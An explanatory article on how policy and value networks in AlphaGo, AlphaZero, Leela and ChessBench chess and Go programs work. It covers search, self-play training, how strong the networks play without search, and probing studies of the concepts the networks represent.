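# What policy and value networks learn about good moves in chess and Go, with and without search

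## What do policy and value networks do in a game-playing program?

Modern programs that play chess and Go have two learned parts, a policy network and a value network. For any position, the policy network gives each legal move a probability, and the value network predicts the result of the game. The two are often branches of one neural network, which is a long series of arithmetic operations. Its millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, are set by training on games rather than by a programmer. The program also has a search, which is ordinary code that tries out continuations and calls the network on the positions it reaches.

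DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made this design standard. Its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles, by four games to one in March 2016. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero reached a higher level without learning from human games, and AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Leela Chess Zero (Leela for short) is an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero.

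The network can beat some programs that rely on search even when it plays without search itself. Its role in the full program and what its training rewarded help explain how.

### The game tree and two ways to shrink it

In chess and Go, both players can see the whole position and nothing depends on luck, so a single game tree can represent every possible continuation from a position. The current position is the root. Each legal move is a branch to a new position, which has its own branches, and the branching continues until the game ends. A ply is one move by one player.

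In principle, the game tree determines which move is best. Each finished game scores +1 if White won, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black won, and a rule called minimax works backwards from these scores. A position is worth the highest score among the positions one ply below it if White is to move, and the lowest if Black is to move. For example, White might have two options, a rook move and a pawn move. If Black has one losing reply and one winning reply to the rook move, the rook move is worth −1. If Black can do no better than draw after the pawn move, the pawn move is worth 0, so White should play it. Applied all the way back to the root, minimax gives each position its true value, which is the result under perfect play by both sides.

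No computer can search every line of play to the end of the game. A game that lasts d plies, with b legal moves per position, has about b^d possible sequences of moves. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives approximate values of 35 legal moves and 80 plies for chess, and 250 legal moves and 150 plies for Go. There are therefore more than 10^123 sequences in chess and nearly 10^360 in Go.

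A program can skip some of this work without changing the result. In the example above, once the program has found that the pawn move draws, it can discard the rook move as soon as it finds one winning reply for Black, because Black's other replies cannot make the rook move any better for White. Alpha-beta search, the standard method in chess programs for decades, applies this cut throughout the tree. This greatly reduces the work, but the tree is still far too big to search completely.

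A program can use judgement to reduce the search in two ways. It can stop after a few plies and estimate who is winning, which reduces the depth of the tree, and it can ignore moves that look bad, which reduces the breadth. Looking six plies ahead in chess at every legal move means examining about 1.8 billion sequences, while considering only five moves per position reduces this to 15,625. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) discussed both ideas. It combined minimax with an approximate scoring formula and distinguished programs that examine every move from programs that examine only selected moves. In AlphaGo and its successors, the value network estimates who is winning and the policy network selects which moves to examine. A bad estimate from the value network can lead the search to prefer a worse move, and if the policy network gives a good move a tiny probability,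 the search may explore it little or not at all.

### Hand-written and learned evaluations

For most of the history of computer chess, people wrote the estimate by hand. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the version in Stockfish 8, the open-source program that served as AlphaZero's opponent. It computes a list of features of the position, among them material, mobility, pawn structure, king safety and the squares on which the pieces stand. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

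v(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + w₃φ₃(s) + …

Here s is the position, each φ is a feature and each w is its weight. Suppose White has won a knight for two pawns but has an exposed king. With invented numbers, the sum might be +3.0 for the knight, −2.0 for the pawns and −0.6 for the king, a total of +0.4 pawns in White's favour. Anyone who disagrees with the total can find the term responsible. The formula is reliable only in quiet positions, with no captures or checks pending, so Stockfish 8 first ran a small extra search to play out the exchanges.

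No formula for evaluating Go positions ever worked well. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) attributes this to the subtlety of the game. Nobody found successful rules of thumb, so the knowledge had to come from machine learning. Before that, Go programs estimated who was ahead using rollouts, which are games played from the current position to the end with quickly chosen, partly random moves. One rollout is weak evidence, but the average result of thousands gives a usable estimate. Programs built on rollouts reached strong amateur level.

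AlphaGo's value network could evaluate a position with one calculation instead of many rollouts. Silver and colleagues tested both methods on positions from expert games and found the network consistently more accurate than rollouts that used the program's fast move-picker. It was nearly as accurate as rollouts that used AlphaGo's strongest policy network, with 15,000 times less computation. AlphaGo still averaged the two estimates, which worked better than using either alone. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero dropped rollouts entirely.

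AlphaZero's network evaluates a position without a list of terms. It takes in the placement of the pieces, a few facts about the rules (such as castling rights) and the recent history of the game, and passes them through dozens of layers. The effect of one piece on the output can depend on all the others. A weighted sum with fixed weights cannot capture this dependence, which also prevents anyone from working out the evaluation by reading the network's weights. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, published in *Science* the following year, Silver, Hubert and colleagues pointed to games in which AlphaZero gave up pieces for a long-term advantage as a sign that its evaluation depends more on context than a rule-based one. A few such games are suggestive evidence at best, since the search also influenced every move.

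Stockfish was once the best example of a program with a readable, hand-written evaluation, but it no longer has one. It added a small, fast neural network in 2020, and its developers removed the old formula in version 16.1. Version 19, released in September 2026, still receives some inputs that people designed, such as pairs of pawns, but its weights come from training on hundreds of billions of positions. According to the Stockfish team, a strong Leela network rescored all of these positions. That network was trained the way AlphaZero was, so Stockfish's evaluation now derives partly from it.

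### One simulation of the search

AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) rather than alpha-beta. MCTS grows a game tree one simulation at a time, using the results so far to choose where to search next. "Monte Carlo" refers to the random rollouts used in earlier versions of the method. For every move a in every position s of the tree, the program stores the prior P(s,a), which is the probability the policy network gave the move before any search; the visit count N(s,a), the number of simulations that have tried it; and Q(s,a), the average value of the positions those simulations reached.

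A simulation starts with selection. From the root, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

until it arrives at a position that the network has not yet evaluated. The sum Σ N(s,b) runs over all legal moves b in the position, so it is the total number of visits to those moves, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), gave this rule for AlphaGo Zero, and AlphaZero took it over. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second is a bonus for moves that the policy network rates highly and the search has tried seldom. Each visit to a move shrinks its bonus, while visits to its rivals slowly raise it.

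An invented position with three legal moves, 16 visits so far and c = 1 shows the two terms at work:

| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Average value Q | Bonus | Q + bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight move | 0.6 | 12 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Bishop move | 0.3 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Pawn move | 0.1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The policy network gave the knight move the highest probability, and most of the search's simulations so far have tried that move. But the bishop move has scored better on average in its three simulations, so the next simulation tries the bishop move again.

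Expansion and evaluation come next, and one call to the network covers both. The program adds the new position to the tree and uses the policy output to set the priors for that position's legal moves, each starting with zero visits. The value output v estimates the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. If the game has already ended, the program uses the actual result instead.

The last step is backup. The program goes back along the path to the root, adds one to each move's visit count, and updates each move's average with the new value, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves. Suppose the new value for the bishop move is −0.6. Its average, now over four visits, drops from 0.20 to 0.00, and its total falls to about 0.25. The next simulation returns to the knight move, whose total is now about 0.29.

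AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move of its training games, and AlphaZero ran 800. In competitive play, the program chooses the move with the most visits. Visit counts are more reliable than average values because a high average may come from a few lucky simulations, while a move gets hundreds of visits only if it keeps scoring well.

MCTS averages the values of the positions it searches below a move, whereas minimax uses the value of the best reply. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits a neural network because it tends to cancel the network's occasional large errors, while minimax can pass the worst error up to the root. This argument is plausible but cannot be the full explanation, since Stockfish now combines alpha-beta search with a neural network and wins most major engine tournaments.

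In the *Science* match, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish 60 million, but AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games and lost only 6. Silver and colleagues credit the network with directing the search to the most promising lines. Stockfish has since become faster, and its developers report over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware.

### Learning from self-play

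The first AlphaGo's policy network trained on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the human player's move. It correctly predicted 57% of the moves in games it had not seen. It then trained further by playing against earlier versions of itself, this time to win rather than to imitate human players.

AlphaGo Zero starts from random weights and generates its own training data by playing games against itself, running the full search before every move. For each position, it records the share of search visits that each move received, written π. Once the game is over, it also records the result z, which is +1 if the player to move won and −1 if that player lost. Training then adjusts the weights to bring the policy output p closer to π and the value output v closer to z. The improved network guides the search in the next batch of games, and the cycle repeats. AlphaGo Zero's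 first run took three days and 4.9 million games.

Both aims sit in one formula, the loss, which training tries to make small:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

(The full version adds a small penalty on large weights.) The first part is the squared error of the predicted result. The second, the cross-entropy, is lowest when the policy's probabilities equal the search's visit shares. Suppose a search of 800 simulations visits one move 480 times, another 240 times and a third 80 times, so that π is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A network that gives these moves 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has a cross-entropy of about 1.29. Matching the search exactly would lower it to 0.90.

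So the policy network is trained to give, in one calculation, the answer that the search needed 800 calculations to find. Silver and colleagues describe the search as a way of improving a policy. Its visit shares usually select much stronger moves than the raw network does, and training the network to match them builds that improvement into its weights. The next search begins from better priors and can improve on them again. A network that later plays without search therefore gained much of its skill from search. It has learned from the results of millions of searches, although the loss doesn't require it to reach those results in the way the search did.

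The training targets also limit what the outputs mean. The value network predicts the result of games between copies of the program, which can differ from the result under perfect play. If both sides misjudge some type of position in the same way, the mistake may never show up in the results. The policy network learns how the search distributed its visits among moves, which can also be wrong.

The value target is noisy as well, because every position in a game is labelled with the same result. When the AlphaGo team trained a value network on complete human games, it largely memorised them. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. Training on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, gave errors of 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new positions.

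AlphaGo used separate policy and value networks. AlphaGo Zero merged them into one network, in which a shared set of layers feeds two small output stages, called heads. The merger made the move predictions slightly less accurate and the value estimates more accurate, and it strengthened the program by about 600 Elo points. Silver and colleagues attribute this partly to more efficient computation, but mainly to training the same layers for both purposes. Move predictions and position evaluations in such a network therefore draw on the same internal numbers.

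Elo, the usual scale for playing strength, predicts scores from the difference between two ratings. A player rated D points above an opponent should score 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) points per game, which is about 0.76 for a lead of 200. AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol, had a rating of 3,739, against 3,144 for the version of a few months earlier, so it should have taken about 97% of the points between them. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only among players who have met directly or through common opponents, so the same rating in two papers may describe players of very different strength. The AlphaGo Zero team included games against human professionals when calculating ratings because ratings from self-play alone were unrealistically high. In chess, frequent draws between strong programs also compress the scale.

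### Inside the network

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by weights, adds the results, and applies a simple non-linear function. The weights stay fixed after training. The numbers that the layers produce for a given position are called activations, and researchers examine them to learn what the network has computed about that position.

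AlphaGo Zero uses a convolutional network, in which each layer computes the numbers for each point of the board from the three-by-three patch around it. This suits Go, where stones interact mostly with their neighbours. But in chess a queen can cross the whole board in one move, and a convolutional network needs several layers to connect the two ends of that move. Newer Leela networks are transformers, like language models, and can connect any two squares in a single layer.

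Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe such a network in *Chessformer*. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, the unit that a transformer processes. Each square starts as a short list of numbers encoding which piece, if any, stands there now and which stood there in the seven preceding positions. The network turns each list into a longer vector, and every later layer updates the 64 vectors together.

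The network passes information between squares through attention. The layer computes a query, a key and some content to pass on from each square's vector. It scores how well each square's query matches every square's key, then converts the scores into weights that add up to one for each query. Each square receives the weighted average of the content from all 64 squares. A layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads (unrelated to the policy and value heads), and different heads can follow different relations between squares. Between attention steps, a small network processes each square separately.

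*Chessformer* adds a second score to the ordinary one for each pair of squares, based on their geometry and a summary of the whole position. In one example, the network scores other squares for c1, where White has a rook. The ordinary scores favour important pieces, the geometric scores favour squares a rook's move away, and the combined scores favour c5, where Black has a pinned knight. To check whether the two kinds of score differ this way in general, Monroe and colleagues measured both on 30,000 positions, in a version of the network that predicts human moves. For a given square, the geometric scores stayed similar from one position to the next, with an average correlation of 0.77, against 0.23 for the ordinary scores. The network does seem to handle a piece's geometry largely separately, although in some heads the geometric scores shift between opening and endgame.

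Each layer adds its output to the vectors it receives instead of overwriting them, and the running total for each square is called the residual stream. AlphaGo Zero's network also adds this way, using connections that carry a block's input around the block. So the final vector for a square is the sum of its starting vector and every layer's output. Researchers can inspect the total at any depth or isolate the contribution of one part.

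At the end, the policy head compares each square as a starting point with each square as a destination, producing a 64-by-64 grid of scores. For example, the entry for e2 and e4 is the score for moving from e2 to e4. The program discards illegal moves and turns the remaining scores into probabilities. The value head averages the 64 vectors and outputs the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

The program can play without building a search tree in two ways. It can choose the move with the highest policy probability, which takes one pass through the network. Or it can try each legal move, evaluate the resulting position with the value head and choose the move that scores best, which takes perhaps 20 passes and amounts to a one-ply search.

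Researchers study what happens between a network's input and output by either reading its activations or changing them. They might train a probe, a small model that tries to tell from the activations alone whether a knight is pinned. If the probe succeeds on new positions, the activations contain that information in a recoverable form, but the network may not use it. Researchers can also set some activations to zero (ablation) or replace them with those from a similar position in which the knight is free (activation patching), and then let the rest of the calculation run. If the preferred move changes, those activations had a causal effect on the choice. This is stronger evidence of use, but the altered activations may form a combination that no real position produces, and the network's response to it may not reflect how it ordinarily plays.

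## How can a network that does not search beat a program that does?

A program that searches has to evaluate the positions where its search stops. If it evaluates them badly, it can examine millions of positions and still choose a poor move, and a network with better judgement can beat it without searching. This happened first in Go, where programs searched a great deal but evaluated positions poorly.

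### Search-free play in Go

*Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2015) describes a 12-layer network trained to predict the next move in human games from the online server KGS. On games kept out of training, the network's first choice matched the human move 55% of the time, compared with 35% to 39% for some of the strongest Go programs of the day. A 6-dan amateur who co-wrote the paper scored 52% on a small sample.

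A score of 55% is better than it sounds, because many positions have several good moves. The human player's move was among the network's ten highest-ranked moves 94% of the time, even though a Go position can have hundreds of legal moves.

The network also received the rank of the player it was supposed to imitate. Set to imitate a 1-dan player, it scored 49% against a fixed opponent, and set to 9 dan, it scored 68%. So although most of its training games came from weaker players, it did not have to play like them. For the main test, Maddison and colleagues set the rank to the maximum and had the network play its most probable move every time, with no search:

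| Opponent | Rollouts per move | Games the network won |
|---|---|---|
| GNU Go | none | 97.2% |
| MoGo | 100,000 | 45.9% |
| Pachi | 10,000 | 47.4% |
| Pachi | 100,000 | 11.0% |
| Fuego | 10,000 | 23.3% |
| Fuego | 100,000 | 12.5% |

GNU Go is an older program with a traditional search, and the other three use MCTS with rollouts. With 10,000 rollouts, Pachi visits about two million positions before each move. The network evaluated one position per move and won almost half the games. But with ten times as many rollouts, Pachi won nearly nine games in ten.

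Small gains in predicting human moves greatly increased playing strength. A small three-layer network predicted 37.5% of human moves, about as many as the earlier programs did, and won only 3% of its games against GNU Go. A wider three-layer network predicted 48% and won 62%.

Silver and colleagues report that a year later, AlphaGo's policy network won 85% of its games against Pachi at the higher setting of 100,000 rollouts per move, again without search. The network had first learned to predict human moves. It then trained through self-play, which made the winner's moves in each game more probable and the loser's moves less probable.

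Learning to win rather than to imitate probably explains only part of this jump. Raising the win rate against the same opponent from 11% to 85% is a gain of about 660 Elo points. The new network won just over 80% of its games against the version that only predicted human moves, a gain of about 240 points. That version was more accurate than the network of Maddison and colleagues (57% against 55%), and Silver and colleagues found that small gains in accuracy brought large gains in strength. This comparison is rough because Elo differences don't add up exactly across opponents with different styles.

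### What rollouts miss

A rollout shows how a position turns out when weak players finish the game. Suppose White has just attacked a large group of black stones that Black must save to win, and only one reply saves it. Strong players would always find that reply, so Black is winning. But if the program's quick move-picker finds it in only a quarter of rollouts, White wins about 75% of the rollouts and appears to be well ahead.

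More rollouts don't fix this. With 10,000, the random error in the average is less than half a percentage point, but the average is still about 75%. The search tree can correct the mistake if it grows far enough to include the saving reply, because the search then visits that reply more and more often as it scores well for Black. Positions beyond the edge of the tree still get the misleading estimate.

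AlphaGo's fast rollout policy matched the human move only 24% of the time. It chose a move in 2 microseconds, while the policy network took 3 milliseconds, 1,500 times as long. Rollouts by the policy network would have been much more accurate, but far too slow to use during a game.

The value network came close to the accuracy of such rollouts with 15,000 times less computation. Counting network calls gives about the same ratio. For each test position, Silver and colleagues had their strongest policy network play 100 games to the end. At roughly 150 plies per game, this takes about 15,000 calls to the policy network, while the value network runs only once.

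The value network can do this because most of the computation took place during training. It was trained on positions from games between copies of the strong policy network, each labelled with the result of its game. One result is weak evidence about one position, but similar groups of stones appear in many games. If groups like Black's usually survived, training taught the network to give such positions a high value for Black. It can then judge the group correctly without working out the saving reply.

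Training compresses the results of millions of games into a value network, which can then judge a position in one calculation. A policy network similarly learns which moves strong players chose or which moves won. This learning happens once, and the program uses it in every later game. Two networks with a few million weights cannot store the answer to every position, so they depend on patterns that new positions share with old ones. They are most likely to go wrong when the result depends on an unusual detail, such as one stone on the far side of the board that changes the outcome of a fight.

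### Learning from a chess engine's search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could learn the results of a chess engine's search. They took the positions from 10 million human games on Lichess, a free chess site. The engine Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds searching each legal move in each position to estimate that move's chance of winning. The resulting dataset, ChessBench, contains 15.3 billion scored moves. One copy of Stockfish would have needed more than 24 years to produce it.

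Ruoss and colleagues trained transformers to predict these scores. The largest, with 270 million weights, takes a position and one legal move and estimates the chance of winning after that move. The program repeats this for every legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate.

The network cannot simply have memorised the answers. Ruoss and colleagues tested it on 10,000 chess puzzles, and only 1.3% of the starting positions were in the training data. It solved 95.4% of the puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if every move in the solution was correct.

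The network depends on familiar kinds of positions. A smaller version had a rating of 2054 against other programs in ordinary chess, but only 1539 in Chess960, which shuffles the back-row pieces at the start. The two games are rated separately, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but the separate ratings alone can't easily explain a difference of about 500 points.

### Why the same network has ratings of 2895 and 2299

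In blitz (fast games) on Lichess, the largest ChessBench network reached a rating of 2895 against humans, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. Against other programs on the site, its rating was 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three explanations for the gap but did not measure how much each contributes.

One explanation is that humans and programs seldom play each other on Lichess, so their ratings come from largely separate groups of players. The same rating may mean different things in each group.

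Another explanation is that humans often resign when they are clearly losing, while programs play on, and the network was bad at finishing games. Its training data scored every forced checkmate as 100%, so it had no basis for choosing a quick mate over a slow one. It could switch between winning plans without completing any of them. To reduce this problem, Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish once the network's five best moves all scored above 99%. If Stockfish also evaluated the position as won, the program played whichever of the five moves Stockfish rated highest. The ratings therefore include a little help from search, but only in games that the network had almost won.

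The third explanation is that programs punish tactical mistakes that humans miss. Strong players who reviewed the games found that most of the network's losses to programs were each explained by a single tactical blunder. In one game, the network captured a pawn with its bishop, and the opponent won the bishop by advancing a pawn to block its retreat. A search of a few plies would normally catch such a mistake.

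The number 2299 also appears in later tournaments, but not as a new measurement. Every tournament needs a reference point for its ratings, so Ruoss and colleagues fixed their largest network at 2299 and calculated everyone else's rating from there. Monroe and colleagues did the same when they tested Leela-CF, a 191-million-weight Leela network with the Chessformer design:

| Network | How it chooses | Elo | Operations per move |
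|---|---|---|---|
| Leela-CF | by policy | 2374 | 7.6 billion |
| Leela-CF | by value | 2466 | 152 billion |
| ChessBench, 270 million weights | by predicted score of each move | 2299 (fixed) | 427 billion |

Leela-CF's rating leads of 75 and 167 points mean it should score about 61% against the ChessBench network when it chooses moves by policy, and 72% when it chooses them by value. If Monroe and colleagues had instead fixed the ChessBench network's rating at 2895, Leela-CF's ratings would have been 2970 and 3062, with no change in its play.

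Leela-CF, when choosing moves by policy, was stronger than the ChessBench network with about 1/56 of the computation. Its design suits the chessboard better, for the reasons given in the previous section, but it was also trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design.

### How much search was really missing?

The networks beat programs that combine search with weaker judgement, so none of these results compares judgement alone with search alone. Pachi and GNU Go contain knowledge of Go that their programmers wrote by hand, and Pachi uses this knowledge to direct its search.

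The early Go networks also had some help from ordinary code. Maddison and colleagues gave their network facts about each possible move, such as how many stones it would capture. One input showed whether a move would win a ladder, a zigzag chase that can run right across the board. This required reading ahead, which the code did before the network received the position. The help was probably small. Maddison and colleagues expected similar results without it, and AlphaGo's network predicted 57.0% of human moves with the extra inputs and 55.7% with only the board and the recent moves.

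The chess networks play without search, but much of what they learned came from programs that search. The ChessBench network learned from Stockfish's searches. Leela-CF learned from games in which an earlier Leela network searched about 600 positions before each move. Monroe and colleagues found that the strength of this earlier network combined with search mattered far more than the type of network used.

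AlphaGo's policy network is an exception. It first learned to imitate human players, who had looked ahead, and then improved through self-play games that involved no tree search. A network can therefore become strong enough to beat Pachi without learning from a searching program's moves.

Choosing moves by value raises a different problem, because it includes a small search. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, describe it as emulating a search of depth 1. Leela-CF gained 92 points when it chose by value instead of policy, and an older convolutional Leela network gained 72 in the same tournament. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) puts the typical gain in puzzle tests at about 150 points.

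Looking one ply ahead may explain only part of this gain. Ruoss and colleagues trained three small networks on the same number of examples. The first scored the position after each move, so the program had to make the move before calling the network. The second scored each move from the current position, so the network itself had to compute the move's effect. The third learned only to predict Stockfish's best move.

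The first two were almost equally strong, and both were about 250 Elo points stronger than the third. Having the code make the move for the network did not measurably help. Both of the stronger networks learned from numerical scores and compared the legal moves one by one. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that the third network did worse mainly because the best move on its own carries less information than a score. Leela's policy network learns from the search's visit shares for all moves, which may be why it falls less far behind.

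### Against modern engines

The tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues also included programs that searched. All the ratings below use the same reference point:

| Program | Policy only | Value only (one ply) | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 (400 simulations) |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 (400 simulations) |
| ChessBench, 270 million weights | – | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish 16 | – | – | 2711 (50 ms per legal move) |
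| Stockfish 16 | – | – | 2935 (1.5 s per position) |

(The ChessBench network appears in the middle column because it compares all legal moves, although the program does not make them on a board first.)

Every program that searched finished above every network that did not. Leela's network, choosing by value, came closest. It was 52 points below AlphaZero with 400 simulations, so it should score about 43% against it. In the later tournament, Leela-CF's rating of 2466 was almost the same as AlphaZero's 2470, but the two did not play each other. A good enough network that compares all the moves can apparently make up for a few hundred simulations guided by a weaker network.

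Limiting the opponent's search is a more direct way to measure how much search a network can make up for. In *Leela vs Stockfish* (Jon Mike, 2019), a Leela network played its most probable move while Stockfish 10 searched a fixed number of positions per move. Leela won 51–4 when Stockfish searched 1,000 positions and 42–11 when it searched 2,000. At 5,000, Leela was slightly ahead, 30.5–24.5, and at 10,000 it lost 22–32. Jon Mike estimated that the two were equal when Stockfish searched about 4,500 positions, or seven to eight plies.

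Most of these matches had only about 54 games, so the estimate is rough. Leela scored 31% against a search of 6,250 positions per move but 58% against one of 7,000, which can only be chance. The network still clearly beat an alpha-beta search, though a very short one. At the speed Stockfish reached in its match against AlphaZero, searching 4,500 positions takes less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

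Stockfish 10 still had a hand-written evaluation, but most modern engines now use a neural one. In *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, a hobbyist chess programmer compared the two using Stockfish 13, which could run with either. In long searches, the neural version needed only one sixteenth as many positions to reach the same strength. With fewer than about 700 positions per move, the hand-written version was just as good. A better evaluation can therefore greatly reduce the amount of search needed, even when the search method stays the same.

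In the same test, Leela's network rated above 2200 Elo with no search and around 3000 with 100 positions per move. Stockfish needed fewer than 100,000 positions to beat Fruit, an older engine rated 2830 that was used to tie the scale to human ratings. More search kept helping, but each doubling of positions added less than the one before.

### When enough search must win

A minimax search that reached the end of every line would not need to estimate the value of positions along the way, and it could not lose to a network from any position that was not already lost. Silver and colleagues point out that MCTS also approaches perfect play as the number of simulations grows without limit. The exploration bonus keeps returning the search to neglected moves, so the search eventually corrects a wrong initial estimate.

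Chess is too big to search completely, but researchers have solved every endgame with up to seven pieces and stored the results in databases called tablebases. Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection*, used tablebases to check Leela's moves in endgames with three and four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

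The four-piece endgames contained about 20.6 million positions in which Leela could make a mistake. Choosing by policy alone, a strong Leela network made 47,581 mistakes, or about one in 430 positions. With 400 simulations, the same network made 714. In the queen-against-rook endgame, which Haque and colleagues examined more closely, search corrected every policy mistake within a few plies of the end of the game. The remaining mistakes were all in longer wins and draws.

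A search that is too short can also replace a good move with a bad one. In one position where each side had a king and a pawn, the policy network gave a winning pawn move a slightly higher probability than a king move that only drew. But the value network rated the position after the king move higher, and Leela chose the king move with searches of up to 1,600 simulations. It settled on the pawn move only from about 2,700 simulations. In another position, the policy network's first choice was wrong, and the search took about 12,000 simulations to find a winning move. The search must go deep enough to reach positions that the value network evaluates correctly.

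Even a very large search can misjudge a position. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela built a fortress, a defensive set-up that the opponent cannot break down despite having more material. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still scored the game at +7 in its own favour, although +3 already means a winning chance of over 99%. A Leela network with no search gave a probability of 93% to the only move that held the draw, and estimated a 76% chance of a draw.

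Stockfish's search could not easily correct this mistake because each line in a fortress ends with the stronger side still ahead in material and still unable to make progress. If the evaluation overrates the stronger side's chances in all of these positions, searching more of them gives the same wrong answer. The search may not find the draw until the position repeats or each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which can be 100 plies away.

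Monroe and Chalmers picked this position because the network did well in it, so it does not show how often a network detects something that a large search misses. They tested a second example more carefully. Leela, playing Black, trapped a white rook by advancing a pawn. Stockfish searched hundreds of millions of positions but did not detect the danger until several moves later. The network alone gave the pawn advance a probability of 37%, more than any other move. When Monroe and Chalmers removed a white pawn that helped to trap the rook, the probability fell to under 5%.

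## Do the networks represent the concepts human players use?

Chess players explain moves in terms of material, king safety, weak pawns and open files. Nobody taught AlphaZero these concepts, but it could have learned them because they help predict who will win, or it could judge positions in an entirely different way. Researchers have found many human concepts in networks that play chess, Go and Hex, mostly by using linear probes. They have much less evidence about how the networks use these concepts.

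### How a linear probe works

A linear probe predicts a property of the position from a weighted sum of one layer's activations:

g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b

Each z is an activation, each w is a weight the researchers fit, and b is a constant. The network's own weights stay fixed. To read the material balance from layer 5, for example, researchers run thousands of positions through the network and record that layer's activations. They also count the material in each position, usually as 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. Then they find the weights that bring g(z) closest to the true balance and test the probe on new positions.

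The usual score for a numerical concept is r²:

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

Suppose the true balances in four test positions are −3, 0, +1 and +6, and the probe predicts −2, 0, +2 and +5. The squared errors add up to 3. The true balances average 1, and their squared distances from that average add up to 42, so r² is 1 − 3/42, or about 0.93. A probe that always predicted the average would score 0. For a yes-or-no concept, such as whether the king is in check, the probe converts the sum into a probability and researchers count the correct answers.

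Researchers keep the probe this simple because the activations also contain the positions of the pieces. A powerful enough probe could compute the concept from those positions, so its success would be little evidence that the network represents the concept.

### Stockfish's concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, searched the AlphaZero network for concepts that ordinary code can calculate in any position. They took some from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation, including material, mobility, king safety, threats, space and the total score. The study's longer 2021 preprint, which has the same title, lists 93 of these Stockfish measures, counting separate versions for each side and phase of the game. The researchers added 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a knight forks two pieces.

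McGrath and colleagues fitted a separate probe for every concept at each of the network's 20 layers. They repeated this for copies of the network from different points in its training, which lasted a million steps (adjustments of the network's weights). They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions and tested it on 30,000 others, all from a set of 100,000 human games. A penalty on each probe's weights made it rely on only a few of its layer's 16,384 activations.

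Many concepts were hard to read from the raw input or from an untrained network. Their scores often stayed low until about 32,000 steps and then rose quickly. In the trained network, they typically climbed over the first ten layers and then levelled off. A second training run gave very similar results. Individual concepts still varied a good deal:

| Concept | How well probes read it in the trained network |
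|---|---|
| Stockfish 8's total score | r² above 0.75 from layer 10 |
| Whether a side can capture the enemy queen | Well, improving over the early layers |
| Whether the opponent threatens mate in one | Well, improving through the whole network |
| Stockfish 8's material score | Best in an early layer, much worse in later ones |
| Stockfish 8's threats score | Fairly poorly, and worse in later layers |
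| Number of pawns on the same colour squares as a side's only bishop | Poorly in every layer |

A network may represent a concept even if the probe for it scores low. Most of the badly read concepts involve pawns, and McGrath and colleagues suspect that the penalty on using many activations lowers their scores. A position usually contains more pawns than any other type of piece, so the probe may need more activations than the penalty allows. Stockfish's threats score combines the threats on the board with a weight for how much each one matters. AlphaZero might detect the same threats but weight them differently, which would also lower the probe's score. Probes read several specific threats accurately, which supports this explanation.

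Material shows how much the result depends on the probe. Probes could read each side's piece total from the raw input, but they could read the difference between the totals only after training, and better in deeper layers. A weighted sum of the inputs gives this difference exactly, so the probe's penalty must have kept it from finding the difference there. Training apparently led the network to store the difference in a few activations. Stockfish's material score, which adjusts the count for other features of the position, became harder to read in the later layers after about 100,000 training steps. The network may use that information in earlier layers and then discard it, or store it in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover.

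McGrath and colleagues also examined the probe's largest errors in predicting Stockfish's total score. In all 12 of these errors where the probe scored White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can leave out such captures because the program plays out exchanges before using it. AlphaZero's network evaluates positions without this step, so it has to take some account of what is about to happen.

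*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a steeper decline in the largest ChessBench network. The researchers used expert-labelled positions to probe it for six strategic concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts. Probe accuracy reached 85% in the early layers but was typically 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. They conclude that the deeper layers represent chess in an increasingly alien way. The decline fits that conclusion, but it would also appear if the deeper layers had finished using the concepts or encoded them in a more complicated form.

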